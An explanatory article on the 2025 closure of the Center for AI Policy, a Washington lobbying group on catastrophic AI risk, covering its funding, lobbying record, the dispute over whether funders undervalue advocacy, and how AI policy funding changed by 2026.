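# Why the Center for AI Policy closed in 2025, and the lessons drawn from it

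## What the Center for AI Policy did and how its money ran out

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small nonprofit in Washington, DC, that lobbied the US Congress to pass binding safety law for advanced artificial intelligence. It opened in June 2023 and ran out of money in mid-2025. Its staff worried more about catastrophes than about the everyday harms of AI. They feared that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, that it could improve itself faster than people can follow, or that humans could gradually lose control as machines take over more of the economy. While many groups study how governments might regulate such technology, CAIP wrote a bill and asked Congress to pass it.

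CAIP depended on money from a fairly small circle of foundations, funds and wealthy individuals who worry about AI risk. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. When CAIP closed, people in that circle disagreed about whether the funders or the organization had failed.

CAIP's legal form further limited who could fund it. Most American charities are 501(c)(3) organizations, whose donors can deduct gifts from taxable income but which may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organization may lobby without those tight limits, but its donors get no deduction. CAIP explained on its donation page that it had chosen to be a 501(c)(4) to have more influence on policy. Many foundations cannot easily give to such organizations, and neither can donor-advised funds, the accounts in which people set money aside for charity before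 choosing a recipient. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, estimated that about 40 percent of its work would qualify for ordinary charitable funding. He was setting up a companion 501(c)(3) to receive it, but the Internal Revenue Service had not approved the application when CAIP ran short of cash.

### Launch and staff

Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). Its launch announcement named Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. The group wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI" and intended to tell policymakers openly that the reason was the risk of human extinction. Its first money came from private donors and from Lightspeed Grants, a program that made quick grants to such projects. The announcement already described CAIP as "funding constrained"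 and left open how many people it could hire.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) said on a later page about its donors that its seed money came from an organization sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. That organization was most likely Lightspeed. The rest of CAIP's funding came mainly from individuals, several of whom had made their fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. CAIP kept their names private. It took no money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware.

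CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and soon afterwards much of the founding volunteer team left for other projects. Green-Lowe moved up to executive director but also kept his old job. He was a Harvard-trained lawyer who had worked on product-safety lawsuits, regulatory compliance and some data science, and he had never formally led an organization. For most of 2024 he drafted CAIP's bill, reviewed other people's bills, recruited and managed the staff, and wrote every funding application, until a director of development arrived in October.

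The people he hired knew Congress better than the founders had. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to John Mica, a Republican congressman, and Kate Forscey had advised Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, on technology. CAIP averaged about six full-time staff over its life and had five or fewer for most of the first year. It reached its full size of ten only in January 2025, so the complete organization that donors were weighing that year existed for about five months.

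### Activity and results

Green-Lowe published a tally of CAIP's work in May 2025. The staff of six had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and put on 20 events. Journalists had quoted them in 46 stories. They had produced 122 blog posts, 70 issues of a weekly newsletter, 16 podcast episodes, 14 research papers and 13 filings to government agencies.

CAIP's main work was meeting with congressional offices. It held 406 meetings over eight quarters, or about 50 a quarter, in a Congress of 535 members. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met about once a quarter, for half an hour, with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. Both statements can be true only if those people number in the dozens. That is plausible, since a few committees handle most technology bills, and the pace presumably rose once CAIP had two experienced lobbyists. But it suggests that CAIP met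 repeatedly with a core group of offices and had little contact with the rest.

CAIP held events mostly to meet staffers it did not yet know. It ran panels on AI and a subject the staffers already worked on, such as music, education or national security, and it hosted happy hours where they could mix with researchers. The most ambitious event was a "demo day" in February 2025, when 14 university groups came to Capitol Hill to show staffers interactive demonstrations of AI risks. Congressman Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. The college network then grew to 25 campuses, and CAIP planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that fall, but it closed before it could do so.

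The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) regarded its model legislation, a complete draft bill for legislators to adopt or adapt, as its most important document. It released the first version in April 2024 and a revised version, the Responsible AI Act, at the end of April 2025. The revised bill would require private safety audits of the most advanced AI systems and allow a federal office to block their release.

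CAIP's results are harder to establish than its activities. Green-Lowe's best evidence is that three congressional offices, all belonging to fairly senior members, accepted CAIP's edits to bills they were drafting. He wrote that the edits did things like widen a safety office's powers, protect the financial independence of safety officials, or give a new power to an agency able to use it. None of the bills passed, which he attributed to an unusually unproductive Congress.

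Green-Lowe did not name the offices, because that would have been a serious breach of etiquette in Washington. That is a respectable reason, but it means outsiders can't compare the drafts before and after, or ask the staffers whether they would have made the change anyway. Small donors had to take his word for it, though a large funder with its own contacts on Capitol Hill could perhaps have asked in private.

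The official lobbying records do not supply the missing details. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* reproduces an early registration in which CAIP stated that its purpose was to support legislation against catastrophic AI risks and listed the House of Representatives as the body it lobbied. It gives no further detail.

CAIP's endorsements are easier to verify. It publicly backed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. The House science committee linked to several of its endorsements. CAIP was the only organization listed in support of a bill that would have provided $5 million to improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. This shows that some offices found CAIP's support useful, but not that it changed any votes. These bills did not become law either.

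CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress who had pledged to promote AI safety. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later wrote to the heads of AI companies to press them on their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe thought the letter's language echoed CAIP's candidate questionnaire. The questionnaire may have influenced the letter, though a congressman with that interest might have written it anyway. When the money ran out, CAIP had fifteen proposals pending for the annual defense and spending bills, several of which congressional offices had invited it to submit.

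After two years, CAIP could not point to any enacted law that it had shaped. Green-Lowe replied that it had never promised one on a schedule. He argued that Congress acts on a new danger when a disaster or a mass movement forces it to, and that CAIP's job was to have a bill and trusted relationships ready for that day. By that standard, two years without a law are little evidence of either success or failure, which makes it hard for funders to decide whether to fund a third.

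### From easy money to none

For much of 2024, the center found it easier to raise money than to hire. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a single half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took him about 80 hours to find and recruit a new employee and about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. He hired as fast as he could find suitable people.

A tax filing confirms that CAIP was financially comfortable early on. Impala, a website that profiles nonprofits, lists revenue of $673,200 and expenses of $301,500 for the "2024 filing year", a surplus of $371,700. That surplus equals CAIP's entire net assets, so the filing must cover its first accounting period, when it had nothing to carry over, though the exact dates are unclear. The budget that Green-Lowe described in 2025 was about $1.6 million a year, more than five times what CAIP spent in that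 first period.

In late 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked for help with its 2025 budget on Manifund, a website where donors can back individual projects. It reported that it had secured enough money to last through the first quarter. It mentioned a recent grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes largely Tallinn's money, and named a lack of funding as one way the project could fail. A few weeks later the team grew to ten people. Green-Lowe afterwards insisted that there had been no budgeting failure, because the team size he chose had looked conservative given the money available in 2024. That fairly describes the mood at the time, but CAIP had reached full size with roughly three months of funding secured, on the assumption that donors would behave in 2025 as they had in 2024.

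They did not. By Green-Lowe's account CAIP's funding fell by more than half. He listed those who had turned it down:

- Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on AI risk
- Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund, which also make or advise on grants in the field
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit
- the blogger Scott Alexander and the grantmaker JueYan Zhang
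- Manifund

The last entry is doubtful, because someone from Manifund replied that they had not spoken with CAIP before and were happy to pass grants along to it. Green-Lowe wrote that none of the others had offered a specific criticism. Some saw better uses for their money or had lost faith in politics as a route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

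By May 2025 CAIP was spending about $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 in the bank, enough to last about five weeks. More than nine-tenths of the budget went to salaries and health insurance, so cutting rent or travel would have saved little. Green-Lowe had considered a smaller team and rejected it. Two lobbyists already had to cover all of Congress, and when CAIP had tried to work without policy experts or organizers, congressional offices had asked whom it represented and it had no good answer.

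Public disclosures confirm part of this spending. Legis1, which tracks Congress, reports that CAIP declared lobbying costs of $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 for the second, when it shut down, so its lobbying continued at almost the same rate until the end. (Legis1's running totals contradict each other, so the quarterly figures are better to use.) The declared costs are about a fifth of what CAIP said it was spending. The gap is unsurprising because such disclosures leave out most of the researchers, organizers and events that support a lobbyist. Green-Lowe's rule of thumb was that influencing Congress really costs three to ten times the declared figure.

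### The appeal and the closure

That May, Green-Lowe appealed to the public, writing that CAIP would have to close unless it received new money within 30 days. He saw five possible sources of larger sums, each with a problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also makes grants, would not announce its decisions until June, and competition was stiff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had said it would limit grants to 501(c)(4) groups, and would probably not pay before September. The Siegel Foundation had not yet agreed to look at an application. A private donor had pledged money to the companion charity, which was still waiting for the IRS. The fifth was a new Manifund campaign for a project on chemical and biological risks. Even generous funding from all five would barely have covered the year.

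Small gifts could not close a gap of that size. CAIP's website accepted up to $10,000 from one person, and at least one supporter gave that much, enough to run CAIP for a little over two days. Another would give only through a pact that released the money if enough others signed up. That was sensible, because a lobbying group's contacts take years to produce results and a rescue lasting a few weeks would have achieved almost nothing. The Manifund campaign worked somewhat like such a pact, with a minimum of $50,000, enough for about eleven days. Tax rules were again an obstacle, because Manifund is itself a 501(c)(3) and can grant only a limited amount to 501(c)(4) groups. It could not be sure of passing on the $400,000 that CAIP hoped for.

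CAIP kept working in the meantime and published a report on AI agents on May 22. Kraus then told newsletter readers in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that CAIP was shutting down for lack of funding. He wrote that in its "last normal week", colleagues had finished estimating what the model bill would cost government and industry, and that Green-Lowe had argued for funding advocates in the series "An Activist View of AI Governance".

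CAIP stopped most of its operations as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It did not dissolve, and a small reserve let it keep reviewing important federal bills in confidence and supporting its grassroots group, the Policy Advocacy Network. CAIP wrote in a notice on its website that it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart. The notice was still there in August 2026, and Impala still lists the organization as tax-exempt.

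Everyone agrees that CAIP closed because donors stopped funding it. Green-Lowe blames funders for preferring research to advocacy, while some funders doubted that CAIP in particular was a good use of money. A former staff member who posts as T_W says both sides were partly to blame.

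## Green-Lowe's case that funders favor research over advocacy

Green-Lowe thought funders' rejections of CAIP were part of a pattern. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the series he published as CAIP ran out of money, he argued that funders worried about AI had paid for too many studies of how to regulate it and too few people to lobby Congress for regulation. If he was right, even a better-run lobbying group would have struggled to raise money.

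### Why he thought more research would add little

Green-Lowe began by arguing that good technical ideas spread more easily than good ideas for regulation. If engineers find a cheap way to make an AI system more reliable, developers will probably adopt it, because they want products that follow instructions. But companies fight a regulation that would restrain them, and the people who could turn it into law have almost no time to read it.

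Green-Lowe estimated how much time a congressional staffer has for each policy proposal. A staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas has 500 hours for each area. If each area has 20 topics and each topic has 25 proposals, each proposal gets one hour a year. Green-Lowe cut this to 20 or 30 minutes to allow for interruptions. The divisors are guesses, and staffers don't divide their time so evenly, but his meetings suggested that basic knowledge was scarce. In December 2024, people in at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data center is.

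Green-Lowe wrote that the value of governance work is something like Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. If P is close to zero, better ideas change almost nothing. But if quality and power each grow in proportion to the number of people working on them, the product is largest when the two groups are the same size. He wanted more advocates than researchers, so he also needed to show that most of the necessary research was finished.

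Green-Lowe argued that by 2025 the field knew enough to justify basic rules such as outside audits and whistleblower protection. He also argued that time was short. Even a bill introduced that May with massive support might not produce working regulations until October 2027. If advocates first needed three years to build that support, the date would slip to 2030.

He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. A thousand builders can make good use of a surveyor, but if only two people are on the site, both should be building. To apply this to AI policy, he ranked work by how many steps separate it from changing AI companies' incentives:

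| Level | Kind of work | One of Green-Lowe's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government | Passing a law that penalizes reckless developers |
| 1 | Politics | Urging California's attorney general to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing model legislation |
| 3 | Commentary | Arguing over how much computing power should bring an AI system under a rule |
| 4 | Theorizing | A 73-page RAND paper on whether AI could cause human extinction |

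Green-Lowe wanted most of the field at level 1 and perhaps 10 or 20 percent at level 2. The scale measures distance from a decision, which is a poor guide to importance. A theoretical paper might persuade a national security expert to take the danger seriously, and that expert might later persuade a senator. Green-Lowe accepted that research can have such benefits but thought one more person knocking on doors would achieve more. He supported that comparison with analogies and his own experience, but no measurements.

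His most concrete evidence was a list of eleven "orphaned" policies. Researchers had proposed them, but as far as he knew nobody had worked them out in detail and promoted them to the people who could adopt them. In 2020 GovAI, a British research institute, suggested that AI companies promise in advance to share most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. Five years later nobody had written a clause that a company could add to its charter. In 2021 LawAI, which studies AI law, proposed that the US government promise not to prosecute AI companies under antitrust law for meeting to agree on safety standards, but no letter making that promise had been drafted for an official to sign.

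Another item on the list, compulsory insurance for AI developers, complicates his argument. The proposal had advocates, including one of CAIP's founders, but it stalled because somebody needed to study policy limits and deductibles, and CAIP never worked out how much coverage a company should carry. Most of the jobs Green-Lowe suggested for these orphaned proposals involve working out details like these, so his list is better evidence of a shortage of drafters than of lobbyists.

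A commenter objected that any field should have many more ideas than drafts, since most ideas turn out to be bad. The commenter thought only about four of the eleven were clearly good. Green-Lowe replied that he objected to how much more time the field spent discussing ideas than drafting them, not to the number of ideas.

### The count of researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe estimated the imbalance in May 2025 from organizations' websites and, to a lesser extent, LinkedIn. He sorted people mainly by job title, putting researchers, fellows and policy analysts in the research group and staff in government relations, communications and engagement in the advocacy group. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organizations did. He left out government employees, most students, and anyone working on technical safety, recruitment, fundraising or conferences. He counted 202.5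 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates on US policy, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

Outsiders can't easily check this because Green-Lowe never published the list. Some of the groups on it prefer not to be known as AI safety organizations, and he feared that a dispute over naming them would distract from his argument. He offered to show the list privately to people with a specific concern about the method.

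The effect of some of his exclusions can still be calculated. He didn't count CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Adding all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1 to 1. He also didn't count the 22 people at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Adding them as researchers brings the ratio back up to 3.4 to 1. He excluded another 64 researchers at three British groups because they were abroad.

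The job titles are a bigger worry, because a policy analyst at a Washington think tank may spend a good part of the week talking to congressional staff. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional, which lowered the ratio to about 2.8 to 1. The two groups would be equal only if he had misclassified more than a third of his researchers, about 73 people. That seems unlikely for someone who had worked in the field for three years, so the imbalance was probably real, whatever its exact size. T_W, the former colleague who wrote the postmortem, thought the ratio was closer to five to one.

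### The census of grantmakers

Green-Lowe suspected that the imbalance began with the people who award grants. He reviewed the public biographies of staff at five funders that he said supply most of the money for AI safety: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Longview and Macroscopic. He counted someone as a political expert only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading others to take a position.

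He found one person who clearly qualified as a political expert. Five more were close calls, and he counted each as half an expert. Another ten had about a year of incidental experience, such as internships, and he counted each as 15 percent of an expert. The total is 1 + 2.5 + 1.5, or 5 experts. He also found 15 people with mainly academic-style backgrounds. He added half of each close call and half of three of the people with incidental experience, which makes 15 + 2.5 + 1.5, or 19 researchers. That is 3.8 researchers for each political expert.

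The ratio of researchers to political experts depends heavily on the five positions that were hard to classify, some of which were unfilled jobs at Longview. It would be 2.2 to 1 if all five were political experts and 8.6 to 1 if all were researchers, so researchers outnumber political experts either way.

Green-Lowe noticed that this ratio was close to the one he had found across the field, and inferred that grantmakers were funding people like themselves. But academics did much to start the field, so researchers were the obvious people both to hire as grantmakers and to fund. Funders who already thought research more valuable might also have chosen staff who could judge it. Either explanation would make the two ratios similar without any prejudice against lobbyists.

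Comparing the funders with one another would be a better test. Green-Lowe rated the Survival and Flourishing Fund above average for political experience, and it supported CAIP and several other lobbying groups. That fits his theory, but it is a single case, and Tallinn, the fund's main donor, may just be more willing to pay for advocacy.

Funders also consulted outsiders who knew Washington. Green-Lowe discounted this advice because he had heard that some of the advisers were first-time congressional fellows. He sent all five funders a draft a week before publishing it. Several corrected factual errors, but in his view none answered his main criticism. One grant manager told him that complaining in public could make it harder to recruit the experienced people he wanted funders to hire.

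Green-Lowe inferred bias mostly by elimination. He rejected the objective reasons for preferring research and concluded that the funders' preference must be personal. His conclusion therefore depends on how well he answered the other explanations. He also blamed informal procedures, such as the lack of a scoring rubric.

### Other reasons to prefer research

The tax rules that narrowed CAIP's choice of donors explain part of the gap. One commenter, T_W, estimated that these rules put about 38 percent of American giving effectively out of reach of any 501(c)(4), though some large funders had found ways to give to such groups. Another commenter pointed out in 2026 that charities campaigning on AI risk, such as PauseAI US, were also short of money, even though gifts to them are deductible. Donors seem to have reasons besides tax for holding back.

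Some of that reluctance came from the donors. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy directed. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy, so his team recommended such projects to other donors. He said that millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but that after years of searching his team had found few projects good enough to fund. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Open Philanthropy's choices had kept it from meeting most of the people who could do the work.

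CAIP worked with both parties, so this exchange applies to it only indirectly. But the exchange weakens Green-Lowe's proposal to hire grantmakers with more political experience, because hiring them won't free up money for a kind of politics the donor dislikes.

Some funders also feared that advocacy could do more harm than a useless research paper, which mostly wastes money. In Green-Lowe's formula, putting more power behind a bad idea makes the result worse. Lobbyists could turn AI safety into one party's cause, or win a flawed law that Congress never repeals. T_W found that Congress has averaged less than one full repeal per two-year term.

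Green-Lowe thought about four hours of training per person would stop most well-meaning advocates from sounding partisan. He also recommended backing bills with sponsors from both parties and hiring staff from both. T_W added that AI was becoming a political issue whatever safety groups did, and that a law could include an expiry date. These are decent answers to the fear of clumsy lobbying but weaker answers to the fear of bad law, because advocates can't be sure Congress will keep the expiry date.

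Another worry was that advocacy would alert opponents. Green-Lowe replied that they were already alert. He said Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, at least one of whom would notice a safety bill. A commenter objected that outside lobbyists usually serve many clients, and that several from one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety group. Green-Lowe said he meant the number only as a count of people watching, and it is adequate for that purpose.

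Funders also worried that weak groups would use up the attention policymakers have for AI safety. T_W argued that AI safety groups compete for a staffer's time mostly with other causes rather than with each other, and that a good first meeting makes a second one easier to get. The example was Congressman Bill Foster, who came to CAIP's demo day and later attended other AI safety events. But Foster is a scientist who already cared about the subject, so he was probably one of the easiest members of Congress to interest in it. His attendance is also weak evidence about whether a bad meeting leads an office to decline the next invitation.

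T_W began the postmortem believing that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funders, T_W concluded that few rejected advocacy altogether but many set a very high bar for it. This explanation fits the evidence better than Green-Lowe's account of bias. A very high bar could still leave good groups without money, since one that keeps out every harmful lobbyist will also keep out some useful ones.

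### How much money went to advocacy

T_W also tried to estimate advocacy's share of all AI safety funding. Direct advocacy received less than 2 percent of the funding in grants that had been made public. But many political grants are private, and someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5 percent as a best guess. That would be $20 million of the total of about $800 million spent each year.

Both numbers are very uncertain. T_W was 90 percent confident that the share was between 1 and 15 percent, and put total spending between $400 million and $2 billion. Combining the extremes gives a range of $4 million to $300 million. Green-Lowe's headcount allows a rough check. CAIP planned to spend about $160,000 a year per employee, and at that rate his 55.75 advocates would cost about $9 million, which is less than half of T_W's figure but the same order of magnitude.

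The 2.5 percent figure also overstates the imbalance, because the total includes technical research on making AI systems safe, which lobbying could not replace. Within governance work alone, advocates are about 22 percent of the staff by Green-Lowe's own count.

### Funding since the closure

If Green-Lowe's complaint was about Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, little has visibly changed. The organization, since renamed Coefficient Giving, still gives its public grants overwhelmingly to 501(c)(3) organizations. Its one notable public grant to a 501(c)(4) was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan lobbying group, in August 2024. In 2025 it gave nearly $40 million to a single fellowship for AI safety researchers.

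The larger change came in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports rules for AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), the group wants more openness from AI companies and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. It is linked to two super PACs, one for each party, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates.

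By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). That is four times T_W's estimate for the whole field in a year, although some of it may pay for election campaigns, which T_W didn't count. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million. It said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence elections.

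Public First Action has also spent on the kind of persuasion that Green-Lowe wanted. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a campaign to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans. The campaign's $15 million budget would have paid for CAIP at full size for about nine years.

Supporters of lighter AI regulation also have a lot of money. Their super PAC Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders gave political groups more than $180 million before the midterm elections. That total includes money from Anthropic, which backs candidates who favor AI safety, so not all of it was given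 to oppose regulation.

More money may come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). In *The Flood*, published in mid-2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted that many employees would soon become very rich as their companies sold shares to the public, and that some would spend heavily on politics. He thought only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington were ready to use the money, and that most of them followed the same strategy.

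Leicht's example was a draft bill that would have written the strictest state AI laws into federal law and, in exchange, blocked many other state rules. Leading safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against one of its sponsors. Leicht's point was that a politician who wanted to make that trade had no well-funded safety group to turn to. He liked the bill, which biases his account, but his point doesn't depend on the bill's merits.

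Leicht also described a Democratic primary in New York in which Alex Bores, a state legislator known for AI safety, lost despite about $19 million spent to support him. Opponents spent heavily against Bores, and Leicht believed that such fights were scaring other candidates away from the subject. This partly supports the funders who had worried about a backlash, although a campaign on that scale has little in common with a few lobbyists asking for half-hour meetings.

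*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post, restates much of Green-Lowe's argument and proposes concentrating on the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will decide how far governments go. But the general shortage of money for AI safety advocacy that Green-Lowe described in 2025 no longer exists. Money is still scarce for small, independent groups that lobby on catastrophic risk.

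Even there the evidence is mixed. ControlAI campaigns openly on human extinction, has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries, and in 2026 was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, about the annual rate CAIP was declaring when it closed. In August 2026 CAIP was still asking for $900,000 to reopen, roughly 1 percent of what Public First Action had raised by June. With so much more money around, it is harder to blame CAIP's failure to raise that sum on a general distaste for advocacy among funders.

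## The case that CAIP fell short, and the dispute over how it was judged

Some of the funders who turned CAIP down in 2025 did fund advocacy. Open Philanthropy had backed Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed CAIP itself. Their doubts about CAIP are public because Green-Lowe quoted their refusals in the last post of his series, in June 2025, without naming most of the grantmakers.

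### What the funders told CAIP

Open Philanthropy refused to fund CAIP after several months of discussion. Its grantmaker praised CAIP's thinking on policy and called its lobbying record "better than we initially thought". But the grantmaker still found the record too weak and doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes". Open Philanthropy held 501(c)(4) groups to an "especially high bar", because political sensitivities and the tax rules made donations to them scarce. Several other advocacy groups were doing good work and needed the same money.

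Open Philanthropy thought CAIP was good at developing policy ideas and had shown some ability to educate policymakers and organize supporters, all of which an ordinary charity can do. It found CAIP weaker at extensive lobbying, which was the reason to be a 501(c)(4). A donor who gave CAIP scarce political money would therefore spend part of it, about 40 percent by Green-Lowe's own estimate, on work that tax-deductible gifts could have covered.

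The grantmaker did not explain what "political aptitudes" meant. CAIP's lobbyists had worked for members of both parties, so the grantmaker probably doubted its inexperienced leaders.

Longview's refusal was friendlier and vaguer. Its grantmaker wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that Longview knew of too many promising AI policy projects for its donors to fund them all. The grantmaker added that Longview might recommend CAIP later, though probably not before the end of the year. Macroscopic wrote only that it had consulted its advisers and decided against a grant.

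The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on temporary recommenders who study the applicants for a month or two, according to a comment by one of them on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post for Coefficient Giving. One recommender told CAIP that they were "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Another had found so many excellent policy groups that the fund could not afford to support them all. Some thought other groups had caused more policy changes that would not otherwise have happened than CAIP had, but did not name them.

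The Long-Term Future Fund had sent CAIP a form rejection in March 2024, when CAIP was still raising money easily. One of the fund's managers, who had worked at CAIP until that February, told Green-Lowe that political advocacy seemed unpromising in general and that CAIP was not getting the results he was looking for. He was probably the best informed of the skeptics, but he never wrote out his objections, despite offering to several times. A second manager said he knew too little about CAIP to have a strong view, and a third worried that CAIP was blurring its message about extinction.

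### Hiring, direction and departures

T_W's postmortem is more specific than any of the letters. Several people had told T_W that CAIP's worst mistake was probably hiring too quickly. The rapid hiring put people in jobs that didn't suit them and left gaps in important skills, including technical ones. A reorganization helped, but some people stayed in the wrong roles. CAIP also lacked a clear direction, so its staff pursued different ideas of how to achieve its mission. T_W thought this weakened CAIP's advocacy and contributed to the early departure of two founding team members. T_W would not blame a funder for counting that against CAIP.

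Several people who knew the funders also told T_W that CAIP's own shortcomings explained most of its trouble raising money, which led T_W to give those shortcomings more weight. This evidence is second-hand, but T_W had worked at CAIP and was asking readers to fund more groups like it, so T_W had good reason to play down CAIP's mistakes. None of the people T_W spoke to argued that CAIP had done more harm than good.

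Green-Lowe said there was a shortage of people in the same period. He had hired both AI safety enthusiasts and Washington professionals, expecting them to teach each other, and he acknowledged that this took time. When CAIP tried offering lower salaries in 2024, he wrote, the candidates had "serious and obvious problems". He also wrote that his staff's feedback on his leadership had been overwhelmingly positive, but admitted that employees sometimes flatter their boss. T_W's account suggests he was right to be cautious about it.

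The two accounts also differ on why people left, if Thomas Larsen, the first chief executive, was one of the two people T_W meant. Green-Lowe wrote that Larsen left in spring 2024 because political change was harder than he had expected and CAIP was too weak to succeed in the time he thought was left. Larsen also preferred research, writing and forecasting to the work CAIP needed. Green-Lowe later agreed with a commenter who said that Larsen had lost interest mostly for private reasons and that funders had given his departure far too much weight.

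But the founder's reasons were not all personal. He had concluded that CAIP was too weak to achieve its purpose, and a funder should take that judgment seriously. Green-Lowe accepted that it counted against CAIP. He thought the mission would most likely fail but was worth attempting because so much was at stake.

Larsen's departure cannot be the whole explanation. Another commenter suspected that CAIP had raised money easily because people in AI safety knew and trusted him. But donors were still generous for much of 2024, and late that year, months after he left, CAIP reported a recent grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Either his departure took a long time to affect donors, or they had other reasons to give less, such as the growing number of rival groups that Open Philanthropy mentioned.

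### Whether small donors should have followed the large ones

When CAIP appealed to the public for donations in May 2025, a commenter warned small donors about adverse selection. Groups ask small donors for a rescue after better-informed funders have said no, so those groups are worse, on average, than groups in general. Funders hear criticism in private and have little to gain by publishing it. If they have all declined, a small donor should suspect a hidden reason, even if the group makes a good case, because the funders saw that case too.

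The commenter allowed exceptions for donors who knew why the funders had refused and disagreed, knew as much about the group as the funders did, or had a low opinion of the funders' judgment. But the commenter doubted that the awkwardness of funding politics was the real reason for the refusal. If it were, the funders could have referred less constrained donors to CAIP, or said publicly that they thought well of it.

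Grantmakers writing in 2026 took the same danger seriously. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, put adverse selection among his three most important lessons and compared it to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, a donor who funds a project that everyone else rejected may have made the largest mistake in judging it. JamesÖz (2026), in *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, wrote that bad news about an organization always seemed to reach him informally rather than from the organization itself.

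The refusals should worry a small donor more if the funders judged independently. Suppose a donor initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that CAIP is worth funding. Assume, for illustration, that each funder rejects 70 percent of good groups, for lack of money, and 95 percent of bad ones. One refusal lowers the donor's estimate to 42 percent. Seven independent refusals, one from each name on Green-Lowe's list except Manifund, lower it to 11 percent. If the seven funders were repeating the opinions of two people, the estimate falls only to 35 percent.

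CAIP's case was probably closer to the last of these. At least one Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender had deferred to people in Washington, Macroscopic had asked its advisers, and the Long-Term Future Fund's form letter was a year old. Outsiders don't know how many of these funders had listened to the same few people.

A refusal can also have an innocent explanation. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser listed several reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving respects might still need money. It might be looking for other donors, waiting for an overworked grantmaker to review it, or doing good work that falls just below the required return. He also said he had specific information that made him pessimistic about some recent Survival and Flourishing Fund grantees. He was not discussing CAIP, but his comment shows why outsiders struggle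 to interpret a refusal, since a group can go unfunded because it fell just below the bar or because it has a problem they don't know about.

Michael Dickens, who had ranked CAIP among his top candidates for a donation in 2024, considered these risks and gave $10,000. He believed that US regulation and international treaties were the best way to make AI safe, and that somebody had to write model legislation. As far as he knew, only CAIP and the Center for AI Safety had done so, and CAIP needed money more than the other groups he liked. He guessed that institutions were too timid about politics, especially when a group spoke openly about extinction.

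Dickens also acknowledged that he might be wrong, because CAIP might have a flaw that outsiders couldn't see or might close despite his gift. He accepted the second risk because there was a small chance that his money would keep CAIP open just long enough for other donors to arrive, in which case the gift would have made all its later work possible. The other donors did not arrive, but that November Dickens (2025) wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* that his priorities were "mostly unchanged", so the closure had not put him off AI policy.

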